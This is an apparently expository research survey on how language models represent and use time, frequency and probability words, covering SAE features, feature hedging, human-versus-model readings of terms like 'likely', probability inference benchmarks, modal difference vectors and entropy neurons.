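As with "likely", a feature that detects "soon" doesn't necessarily promote it. The Gemma feature in Neuronpedia's list doesn't promote "soon" but does promote "enough" and "thereafter", which follow it in common phrases. Llama's layer 21 feature promotes "soon" itself, along with "shortly" and, on Neuronpedia's list, the Korean word for "soon". A strong direct effect is therefore possible even though Llama uses separate matrices for reading and writing tokens.

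Llama's layer 13 feature raises both "soon" and "eventually", although the two words suggest very different delays. Both words mean that the event will happen at some unstated time. The evidence is weak because Neuronpedia also lists "fare" and "DTV" among the raised tokens, with effects of about the same size.

A feature for expectation can also lower the scores of words for eventual time. According to Neuronpedia, the "expect" feature in Gemma 2 2B lowers "Eventually", "Gradually" and German "irgendwann" ("at some point"). Three related words in two languages are unlikely to be at the bottom of the feature's token list by chance. The reason may be that writers tend to use "eventually" when they already know how things turned out and "expect" when they don't. The feature also lowers "Epilogue", which fits this guess.

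### Frequency adverbs

Some features simply raise frequency adverbs. One in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B raises "usually" most, by 3.25, followed by "normally", "typically" and "traditionally". Neuronpedia's list of the tokens it lowers includes part of a Japanese phrase for "might", but the programming names around it suggest a coincidence. A layer 12 feature in Gemma 2 9B raises "usually" and "typically", and Neuronpedia shows that it also raises Spanish "suele" and Dutch "meestal", which have similar meanings.

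In layer 24 of Gemma 2 9B, one feature raises "often" by about 0.7 and "sometimes" by 0.61, along with Russian "бывает" ("it happens"). Neuronpedia lists no probability word in the feature's top ten. Feature 557, the "likely" feature in the same layer, has no frequency adverb among the tokens quoted for it earlier. The two features come from dictionaries of different sizes, and the "often" feature is from the smaller one, which has 16,384 features. Even a relatively small dictionary can therefore have a frequency feature with no probability words in its top ten.

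However, two feature labels combine frequency with likelihood. Neuronpedia labels a layer 24 feature in Gemma 3 12B "often, usually, sometimes, potentially", and a layer 17 feature in Llama 3.1 8B has the label "adverbs indicating frequency or likelihood". If the labels are right, one feature can respond to both kinds of hedge.

The token lists don't support more than that. Nine of the ten tokens that the Gemma 3 feature raises most are relative pronouns, such as Russian "которой" and English "which", and the tenth means "including". The label may describe where the feature fires, but not how it affects the next word. The feature may fire where a qualifying remark could begin. That would explain both the label and the pronouns, since a writer could follow "a soup," with "often served cold" or "which people serve cold". The Llama feature raises "very" and "highly", which can follow an adverb,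 but Neuronpedia puts the effect at only 0.07 each.

In Gemma 2 27B, a layer 34 feature promotes words for possibility and suppresses words for frequency. According to Neuronpedia, it raises the logits of "perhaps" by 2.58 and "maybe" by 2.31, and lowers those of "usually" by 2.02 and "often" by 1.48. One unit of activation therefore raises the logit of "perhaps" relative to "usually" by 4.60, which multiplies the odds of "perhaps" against "usually" by about 100, ignoring the final normalisation.

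The tokens the feature raises most are "or" and a question mark, so it may fire where a writer adds a tentative afterthought, as in "in May, or perhaps June". "Usually" would be out of place there, so the feature could lower it even if the model doesn't treat possibility and frequency as opposites. It also lowers "basically", "almost" and "obviously", which are not frequency adverbs. A writer who uses any of these words, or "usually", is still asserting something, whereas one who writes "perhaps" is only suggesting it.

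A label that mentions frequency can be a poor description of a feature, as two more examples show. A layer 8 feature in Gemma 2 9B is labeled "adverbs indicating frequency or manner", but the top tokens on Neuronpedia's list are word endings such as "tically" and "sively". It probably helps to finish long adverbs of any meaning. A feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B has a label about adverbs of "frequency or repetition". According to Neuronpedia, it lowers the model's scores for "always", "generally" and "usually" and raises those for "simply" and "downright", so amplifying it would probably make the model use fewer frequency adverbs.

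### Why a dictionary merges or splits words

Time, frequency and probability words often appear together. Forecasters write "will likely", and English uses "may" and "should" for future events. *Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings* (2026) treats sentences about a future wish or necessity as future even when they contain no auxiliary verb. The data used to train or test features can strengthen this association. On Stanford NLP's page for "phrases indicating future intentions or actions", the top texts mix "is expected to", "plan to" and "anticipate", and some slightly weaker ones contain "likely". One of these, "many will likely remember that Daniel Craig took on the role of Bond", presents a known fact as part of a forecast. A direction learned from such texts could pick up probability along with time even if the model represented them separately.

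*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) notes that a larger dictionary can split general features into specific ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that some features in larger SAEs instead combine several from a smaller one. A larger dictionary might therefore also contain a feature for "will probably" that combines a feature for future time with one for probability.

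*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a fault in narrow SAEs. When an SAE has too few units to represent two correlated features separately, training can make one unit represent a mixture of them. The title refers to hedging a bet, not to hedging language.

A small example shows why. Suppose that a model has two perpendicular directions of length one, $f_T$ for future events and $f_P$ for probability. On 30 per cent of tokens only $f_T$ is present, on 10 per cent both are, and on the rest neither is. The probabilities come from one of Chanin and colleagues' examples, while the meanings are for illustration. The SAE has one unit, which reads and writes along the same direction:

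$$l = \cos\theta \, f_T + \sin\theta \, f_P$$

Without offsets or a sparsity penalty, it rebuilds an activation $a$ as $(l \cdot a)\,l$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert a \rVert^2 - (l \cdot a)^2$. That is $\sin^2\theta$ when only $f_T$ is present and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both are. The average error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A pure time unit has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.1, all of it from tokens where probability is also present. The error is smallest, at 0.070, when $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, or $\theta \approx 16.8°$, which makes the unit about $0.96 f_T + 0.29 f_P$. This mixture does slightly worse on the common tokens but much better on the rare ones, so training favours it.

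The model's directions for time and probability are perpendicular, and the SAE created the overlap between them in this unit. A researcher who saw "tomorrow" and "probably" listed together for the unit might wrongly conclude that the model represents time and probability together. The unit would also respond, at about 0.29, to a sentence like "she was probably asleep", which isn't about the future.

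Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single unit on several such cases. When the two features were independent, the unit learned only the more common one. When they were positively correlated but could each occur alone, the unit mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When they were negatively correlated, the unit learned the more common feature with a negative component of the other, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this. A narrow SAE could therefore also produce a feature that raises "perhaps" and lowers "usually" just because writers seldom use both at the same point.

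To measure the fault in real models, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 units, and continued training alongside an unchanged copy. They then measured how far the old units had shifted along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. The shifts were far larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer than in bigger ones, but they didn't reach zero even at 65,536. The "perhaps" feature in Gemma 2 27B comes from a dictionary twice that size, on a much larger model, so we can't tell from their measurements how much of its opposition to "usually" is due to this fault.

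The number of features an SAE allows to be active per token matters as well as its width. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found in toy models that allowing too few or too many makes the SAE mix correlated features. Widening the dictionary reduces feature hedging but tends to worsen absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one. Feature hedging and absorption can be hard to tell apart. *HiPACE* (2026) rejects feature hedging as an explanation for its results because the directions its features read from and write to are closely aligned, with a median cosine of 0.94 in Pythia-160m. This reasoning is questionable because Chanin and colleagues found that feature hedging changes both directions in roughly the same way, which would leave them aligned.

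Trained SAEs also don't always reach the solution with the lowest loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with known features, expecting them to either recover the features cleanly or merge them, but no run did either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions were typically far from the true ones. The calculation above explains why an SAE might merge time with probability, but it doesn't show that any particular Gemma or Llama feature arose that way.

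Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B are independent, but a small fraction form clusters whose features are active together more often than chance would predict. If a "soon" feature and a "probably" feature were in such a cluster, that could reflect how often people write the two words together as much as a shared concept.

### A test for a shared representation

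Deciding whether a model represents time and probability together requires examples in which the two vary independently:

| | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The ferry certainly left yesterday. | The ferry will certainly leave tomorrow. |
| Probable | The ferry probably left yesterday. | The ferry will probably leave tomorrow. |

With many such sets, a researcher would compute one difference-in-means direction for time (future minus past) and another for probability (probable minus certain). Because every combination appears equally often, the correlation between time and probability in ordinary text can't create an overlap between the two directions. The researcher would then learn the probability direction from past sentences alone and test whether it separates "certainly" from "probably" in future ones. Steering along the time direction would show whether the tense changes while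 the hedge stays the same. The researcher could add "usually" and "always" to test frequency.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, studied tense and aspect. Aspect is the grammatical difference between "she drives" and "she is driving". In Llama 3.1 8B, a future-minus-past direction was almost perpendicular to a direction for aspect, with a cosine of 0.02. They then steered one property and checked whether the other stayed constant. When they asked for a random sentence, steering produced the intended tense in 94 per cent of Llama's outputs, without the text breaking down, and the intended aspect in 66 per cent.

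The steering step is necessary because features with separate directions can still have overlapping effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each SAE feature corresponded to at most one concept, but steering with a single feature generally affected many concepts, even when those concepts were uncorrelated in the training data.

The test should also separate the word "probably" from the probability of the event. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about probable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, to sentences about improbable ones, such as chilling it with snow. The resulting direction correlated well with people's ratings of how likely the events were, although the sentences didn't need hedges to convey likelihood. If a time direction overlapped with the direction for "probably" but not with this event-probability direction,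 the overlap would more likely reflect wording than likelihood.

No published study appears to have run the full test on time words and probability words. The closest is *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), which compared directions for two other properties in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. One property was a preference for immediate or long-term outcomes, and the other was whether a chain of arithmetic contained errors. The cosine between the two directions was close to zero at every layer tested and never statistically significant. However, the comparison used a space reduced to 50 dimensions, where the cosine between random directions is typically about 0.14 in magnitude, so it could have missed a modest overlap.

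The time direction nevertheless predicted errors with an accuracy of 0.73 at layer 10, where 0.5 is chance, while the error direction predicted almost nothing about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this to a shared curved structure. A simpler possible explanation is that measurements along two perpendicular directions can be correlated, as height and weight are when plotted on perpendicular axes. They didn't steer along the error direction, so it is unknown whether changing one property would affect the other.

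## What degree of probability the words stand for

A dictionary feature can show that a model has a direction for "likely", but the feature's token list doesn't show what probability the word conveys. Researchers have mostly studied this from outside the model, by asking it for numbers and comparing its answers with people's. Other experiments have tested whether models internally represent how probable an event is, but they used sentences without hedges.

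### The numbers people give

In 1964, Sherman Kent of the CIA published the first guidelines on what numerical probabilities such words should stand for, to make intelligence reports clearer. Later researchers asked people what the words meant to them, and in 1990 Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 of these studies. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses the pooled figures as its human benchmark. It notes that different populations broadly agreed on most of the 52 expressions, with "possible" as the exception. Some people placed it near zero and others near 50 per cent. Both readings make sense, since "possible" can describe winning the lottery or rain on a cloudy afternoon.

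The probabilities people assign to opposite words don't always add up to 100 per cent. In the pooled data, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 per cent, although one might expect "unlikely" to mean 20 per cent if "likely" meant 80.

### Asking models for a number

Petridis and colleagues tested 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", on 19 models, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open models such as Llama 3 8B. They gave each model one expression at a time, with no sentence around it, and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the event it described would happen. Some models had read the scale backwards in early trials, so the prompt explained that 0 meant the event definitely won't happen, 50 meant a coin flip and 100 meant it definitely will. Each model answered ten times per expression.

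On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and they almost all agreed with the human values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers for the other expressions tended to be higher than people's. The sums for pairs of opposites give an idea of how much higher:

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models |
|---|---|---|
| impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 |
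| very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 |

The models' estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" are a combined 10.7 points above people's, or about five points per word if the difference is split equally. The gap was slightly larger for negative words than for positive ones, by 2.1 points on average, but this difference was at the edge of statistical significance and disappeared when the models also had to explain their answers. The upward shift was clear under both prompts. Petridis and colleagues worry that when a medical assistant calls side effects "unlikely", the patient may infer a smaller risk than the model assigns to the word.

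The gap between models and people was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed about it more than about any other expression. The prompt may have contributed to this by describing 50 as equally likely to happen or not, which made 50 an obvious choice for a model with no particular number for "possible". The study didn't test other wordings of the scale.

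In a second version of the prompt, the models had to justify their number in three or four sentences. Most then gave more consistent numbers across attempts, but the numbers were no closer to people's and differed more between models. Several GPT-5 models gave nearly the same number every time for most expressions, but their numbers for "possible" varied widely once they had to explain them. Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining brings out the two ways people read the word, but ten answers per model were too few to test whether the answers fell into two groups.

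Explanations also led to strange mistakes. When asked about "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano sometimes answered 50, explaining that it had no further context, and once gave an argument that ended in an answer of 90. The open model GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 per cent because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt, with its nested quotation marks, would occur in ordinary writing.

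A model that assigns sensible numbers to words may still choose poor words when given numbers. To test both directions, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that phrase stood for. The error is the average distance between the two numbers over 150 trials.

| Model | Average error | Distinct numbers returned |
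|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.6 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 12 |

Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited number of phrases. If it returns $k$ different, evenly spaced numbers, each covers a stretch of the scale $100/k$ wide, and a random point in that stretch is on average a quarter of its width from the middle. The lowest possible error is therefore $25/k$, or 1.7 for GPT-5.5. Always answering 50 would give an error of 25, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did worse than that. When Petridis and colleagues randomly re-paired the input and output numbers, they couldn't distinguish Mistral 7B's real pairing from chance.

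This matters for the dictionary features because researchers have mostly catalogued them in small models. Llama 3 8B is closely related to Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the "likely" features described earlier. If a model of that size has no stable link between "likely" and a number, we shouldn't expect to find one in its features.

### Why another study found less agreement

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion about older models. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to 17 expressions with those given by 123 people in a survey. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 of the expressions and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely". The two medians matched for "almost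 certain", "highly likely" and "about even". These figures come from the preprint; *npj Complexity* published the study in 2026.

*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), an article about the study for a general audience, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80 per cent while a reader takes it to mean 65. In both studies, therefore, models place "likely" too high. Models also do well on near-certainty and even odds in both, so the studies differ mainly in the size of the gap they report in between.

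Part of the difference comes from the models, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are years older than most of the 19 that Petridis and colleagues tested. The prompts also differ. Petridis and colleagues presented each expression on its own, whereas Tang and colleagues put it into a sentence and asked about the event. For example, they gave the model the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable it thought it was that the other side would launch first. The answer can therefore mix the meaning of "probably" with the model's own opinion about the event. Another of their sentences says that a museum "probably" gets crowded at weekends, which most readers would believe without being told. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Catarina Belem and others in which models gave the same expression a higher number when they believed the statement, an effect much larger than in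 people.

The studies also summarise their results differently. Tang and colleagues counted the expressions for which a statistical test distinguished the model's answers from people's, and such a test can detect a fairly small shift if it is consistent. Petridis and colleagues emphasise how closely the average model follows the human curve, although their own tests found a significant upward shift. An average over 19 models hides the models furthest from that curve. On the other hand, "possible", the expression on which Petridis and colleagues' models did worst, isn't among the 17 in the earlier study.

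Tang and colleagues also tested whether the subject's gender and the language of the prompt matter. With "he" or "she" as the subject, the GPT models' answers varied less than people's, and for several expressions they gave the same number every time. Kejriwal writes that the estimates often become more rigid when "he" changes to "she", and attributes this to biases in the training data. The preprint offers little support for that, since it reports no significant difference between "he" and "she" for any expression except possibly "probably" in GPT-4, where the medians were the same. The rigidity may come from the content of the sentences rather than gender, because all ten gendered sentences describe habits, such as taking the bus to work or reading before bed, while the neutral set also includes forecasts and claims about a military airfield and a scientific theory. A fairer comparison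 would have used the same sentences with "they".

Changing the language had larger effects. In Chinese, the medians for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both GPT models. For "we doubt", they moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. ERNIE-4, a Baidu model trained mainly on Chinese text, also differed by 40 points from the survey of English speakers for that phrase. Translation is a plausible cause. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", and "we suspect they will launch first" suggests that they probably will. If so, the models may have understood the Chinese sentence correctly, and the shift reflects a difference between the two languages.

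### Combining probability words

Someone who understands "likely" should also know what follows from it. If the ferry is likely to be on time and the train is likely to be on time, it doesn't follow that both are likely to be. Suppose that "likely" means 0.7. The probability of both is then

$$0.7 + 0.7 - 1 = 0.4 \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; 0.7$$

The probability that both are on time is at the top of this range if the two always run late on the same days, and at the bottom if their late days overlap as little as possible. If their delays are independent, the probability is 0.49, slightly worse than even odds.

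Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, built an early test of this kind. They generated simple facts, attached a probability word to each, joined them with "and", "or" or "either … or", and used a logic program to compute the probability of the result. A model had to prefer the right probability word for the result over one at least 40 percentage points off. People chose correctly in 97 per cent of the simpler problems. GPT-2 scored 50 per cent, which is chance, and RoBERTa, another small model of that period, scored 63 per cent. RoBERTa reached 98 per cent after training on similar problems, so a small network could learn the task, but RoBERTa had not learned it from ordinary text.

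*QUITE* (2024), a later dataset, has harder problems that require updating a probability on new evidence. It states the premises both in numbers ("in 2% of the cases") and in words ("there is almost no chance"). Comparing a model's results on the two versions can help to show whether its errors come from interpreting the words or from doing the arithmetic.

The most direct evidence for current models comes from Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about 13 patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. One valid pattern goes from "probably" to "might". The invalid ones go from "might" to "probably", from "probably" to "certain", and from two probable events to the claim that both will probably happen.

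Many models were strongly biased towards one answer. When asked directly, the smallest Qwen 3 model accepted 99.7 per cent of the valid inferences, but also 97 per cent of the invalid ones. To expose this bias, Hasan and colleagues computed accuracy separately for questions where the right answer was "yes" and questions where it was "no", and used the lower figure as the model's score. Only nine of the 29 models scored above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.675.

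These scores understate what the best models can do with "probably". Half of the score depends on negated questions such as "Does it not follow that …?", which English speakers often use to invite agreement. A model that reads the question this way and answers "yes" to a valid inference gets no credit. On questions without negation, Gemma 4 31B accepted 98 per cent of the valid inferences and rejected 98 per cent of the invalid ones, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 89 and 87 per cent. Negation does not explain the weaker models' results, because only ten of the 29 models beat chance even when Hasan and colleagues left out the negated questions. Hasan and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the results describe quick answers.

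Models that answer in numbers seem to follow a related rule. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked five recent models for the probability of an event and for the probability of that event together with another. The second number should never be higher, and it was higher in at most 10 per cent of cases. But when stronger evidence should have moved the same models' estimates steadily in one direction, the estimates moved the wrong way in 27 to 47 per cent of cases. Keeping two estimates in the right order is also easier than the inference with "probably", which requires judging whether the joint probability is still above one half.

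### How models represent probable events

All the experiments so far gave the model a probability word or asked for a number. People also judge how probable an event is when the description includes neither. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 sets of event descriptions that differ only in their ending:

| Category | Example | Average likelihood rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
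| Probable | chilling a drink using ice | 92.2 |
| Improbable | chilling a drink using snow | 45.6 |
| Impossible | chilling a drink using fire | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | chilling a drink using yesterday | 4.2 |

The ratings are category averages from 50 people who moved a slider between "extremely unlikely" and "extremely likely". The rating for improbable events is surprisingly high. In this research, "improbable" means unconventional more than unlikely. For example, chilling a drink with snow is unusual, but it works. When another 149 people sorted the descriptions into categories, they called 36 per cent of the improbable ones probable. They usually told impossible events apart from inconceivable ones, although the likelihood ratings for the two were statistically indistinguishable.

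Hu and colleagues then measured how surprising the endings were to language models. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to some text, here averaged over the tokens of the ending $c$ after the shared beginning $b$:

$$S(c \mid b) = -\log P(c \mid b)$$

In three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, average surprisal rose from each category in the table to the next. A simpler model that only counts word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text couldn't separate the four categories. The frequency of the endings doesn't explain the result either, because the inconceivable endings were more common in text than the others, which should have made them less surprising.

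Surprisal also predicted people's likelihood ratings well, but it varied widely among impossible and inconceivable events, nearly all of which people rated close to zero. Surprisal measures how improbable the words are, and a writer may describe an ordinary event in unexpected words. Another dataset pairs "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" with "The scientific research was funded by the traveler". Only the second event is possible, but "microscope" fits the topic better, and in such pairs the impossible sentence systematically gets the higher probability.

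Lepori and colleagues looked for a better measure in the model's activations. They turned the event descriptions into sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer." and recorded the activations at the full stop, when the model has read the whole description. For each pair of categories, such as probable and improbable, they computed a difference-in-means direction, which they called a modal difference vector. The four categories give six of these vectors, one per pair. For each vector, they chose the layer that worked best on sentences held out from the averaging. To classify a new pair of sentences, they projected both onto the vector and labelled the one with the larger projection as more probable.

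Lepori and colleagues took the vectors from one dataset and tested them on three others with different kinds of violation, such as a person born with wings or a laptop buying a teacher. In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories, sometimes by a wide margin. They worked on both the microscope pairs and pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. None of the other methods worked on both. In smaller models, including all four sizes of GPT-2, the results were mixed, and sentence probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones.

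The distinctions appear in a consistent order as models get larger, as training goes on, and from earlier to later layers. Vectors that separate inconceivable events from the rest come first, followed by those that separate probable from impossible, probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Hu and colleagues had also found, using surprisal during the training of one model, that the distinction between improbable and impossible events was the slowest to emerge. Young children also have trouble with it and tend to call unusual events impossible. The vector most relevant to hedging separates probable from improbable events and is among the later ones to form.

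The vectors also reflect how much people disagree. Lepori and colleagues used a sentence's projections onto three of the vectors to predict what share of people would put it in each category. Some of their examples, for Gemma 2 9B, show the predicted and actual share who thought an event possible:

| Someone is about to … | People | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
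| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Sentence probability barely distinguishes being awake for five hours from being awake for five years. The comparison is a little unfair, because sentence probability gives one number per sentence and the modal vectors give three. But Lepori and colleagues also tested sets of three random directions and three directions of high variance in the activations, and the modal vectors predicted people's answers better than either.

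There is preliminary evidence that the vectors affect what a model writes. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B continued "Someone fed the child with a" with endings such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". Steering towards impossible events produced "video game" and "snake", and steering towards inconceivable ones produced "smile". Steering sometimes failed. For example, Llama 3.2 3B still had someone hit a ball with a bat when steered towards the inconceivable. Across 30 sentence openings, the steered text became more surprising in the expected order, from improbable to inconceivable. However, the baseline was the unsteered model. Steering in an arbitrary direction could also make text more surprising, so a comparison with random vectors would make the result more convincing.

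### From a probable event to the word "likely"

Knowing what "likely" means, representing an event as probable and choosing "likely" for that event are three separate abilities. A model could give 70 per cent as the meaning of "likely" when asked, and represent chilling a drink with ice as more ordinary than chilling it with snow. It could still write "likely" mainly because the sentence sounds like a forecast.

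Tang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 chooses hedging words that fit the evidence. One of their questions lists the heights of 20 specimens and asks whether another specimen from the same population is "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below 99. Twelve of the 20 heights are below 99, so the answer should be around "likely" or "maybe". GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency, but it often kept the same word when the evidence changed enough to call for a different one. Asking it to reason step by step clearly helped on only one measure.

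In the round-trip experiment, GPT-5.4 almost always chose the same phrase when it saw the same number again, while Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases in five attempts. These tests are easier than ordinary hedging because the prompt supplies the number or the data. When a model hedges its own answer, it has to produce any estimate behind the word itself, and the word may then mean something else. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a value to each hedge in GPT-4o's answers to science questions so that the values best predicted which answers were correct. The value for "very likely" was 0.36, compared with 0.85 for people.

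None of these experiments connects the word features to the event vectors. Lepori and colleagues didn't test hedging words, and the work on dictionary features didn't measure how probable the events in the text were. Gemma 2 9B would be a good model for testing the connection, since it has both a published "likely" feature and modal difference vectors. A researcher could start by measuring the cosine between the two directions at the same layer. A low cosine wouldn't rule out a connection, because later layers could still use the event vector to determine whether the model writes "likely".

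Steering the model's activations would be a stronger test. The researcher could give the model "Someone will chill a drink using ice. This is" and compare the logits of "likely" and "unlikely" for the next word. The event has to come first, because in "Someone will likely chill a drink using ice" the model has to predict the hedge before the event is described. The researcher would then push the activations at the first full stop towards "improbable" and check whether the logit of "likely" falls relative to that of "unlikely" by more than it does after a random push of the same size. The effect might be modest even if the link exists, because people rated the improbable events near the middle of the scale. If there were no effect at all, the model's choice of "likely" would probably depend on something else, such as the style of the text.

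## Internal signals of uncertainty and of error

To hedge its answers well, a model needs an internal signal of how likely each answer is to be wrong. Researchers have found several candidates, including single neurons in the last layer and features that respond to unfamiliar names. These candidates track different things, which may include how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and whether it recognises the person a question is about.

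### Neurons that flatten the next-token distribution

Some neurons (units in the hidden layer of an MLP) in a model's last layer flatten the next-token distribution but rarely change which token is most likely. Wes Gurnee and others had named them entropy neurons, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. They have unusually large output weights, which training normally discourages, yet they barely change any token's logit relative to the others.

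The explanation lies in the final normalisation. GPT-2 Small turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the vector's space have almost no effect on those logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Before computing the logits, however, the model applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Leaving out its learned weights, this is

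$$LN(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

An entropy neuron makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks everything else in it, and all the logits shrink by the same factor.

Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4. The total length becomes 5, and the logits shrink to three fifths of their former size. Three tokens with logits of 5, 2 and 0 have probabilities of 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent. After the logits shrink to 3, 1.2 and 0, the probabilities are 82.3, 13.6 and 4.1 per cent. The tokens stay in the same order, but the entropy rises from 0.23 to 0.56.

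To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, both normally and with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor removed a substantial part of the change in loss for the six entropy neurons they had selected, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. About 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect ran through the divisor in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma.

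They also discovered token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Those frequencies are a sensible fallback when the context gives few clues about the next token. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, one such neuron raises entropy by making common tokens less likely. The model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, so lowering their probabilities brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

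In GPT-2 Small, an entropy neuron limits the model's confidence when text repeats. When a passage appears twice, a model can predict the second copy very confidently because attention heads called induction heads find the first copy and continue as it did. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small repeated passages of 100 tokens, and the entropy of its predictions fell sharply in the second copy. When they prevented one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation in the first copy, the entropy in the second copy was up to 70 per cent lower still. Switching off three induction heads returned the neuron almost to its first-copy activation, so the heads that make the model confident also activate a neuron that limits its confidence.

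Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging, as in hedging a bet. It slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and lowers it much more when the model is confidently wrong. The loss on each token is the surprisal of the token that came next. In the three-token example, flattening the distribution raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.19 if the favourite comes next, but lowers it from 5.05 to 3.19 if the least likely token does. In one passage, GPT-2 reached "Mes" and confidently predicted "otherapy", but the writer had misspelt the word as "Mesotheraphy". The neuron was active there and reduced the loss. The uncertainty was about spelling, and the neuron did not favour "perhaps" over any other improbable word.

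Later work has narrowed what entropy neurons can explain. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, which had been further trained to act as assistants. Both had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so these neurons can't explain why the models differ in confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirmed in GPT-2 Medium that the neurons act through LayerNorm. It also found that models without LayerNorm are overconfident for reasons beyond the loss of this mechanism. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes adjusting the output in this way from computing confidence in an answer, which a model would need to do to state its confidence as a number.

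### Recognising a name

A model has good reason to hedge or decline when asked about a person it doesn't know. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE features that distinguish names a model knows from those it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They then compared how often each feature fired on the last token of known and unknown names.

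The best features worked for all four types of entity and were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity feature fires on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", while the top unknown-entity feature fires on "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature also fires on "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song, so it doesn't simply detect rare words.

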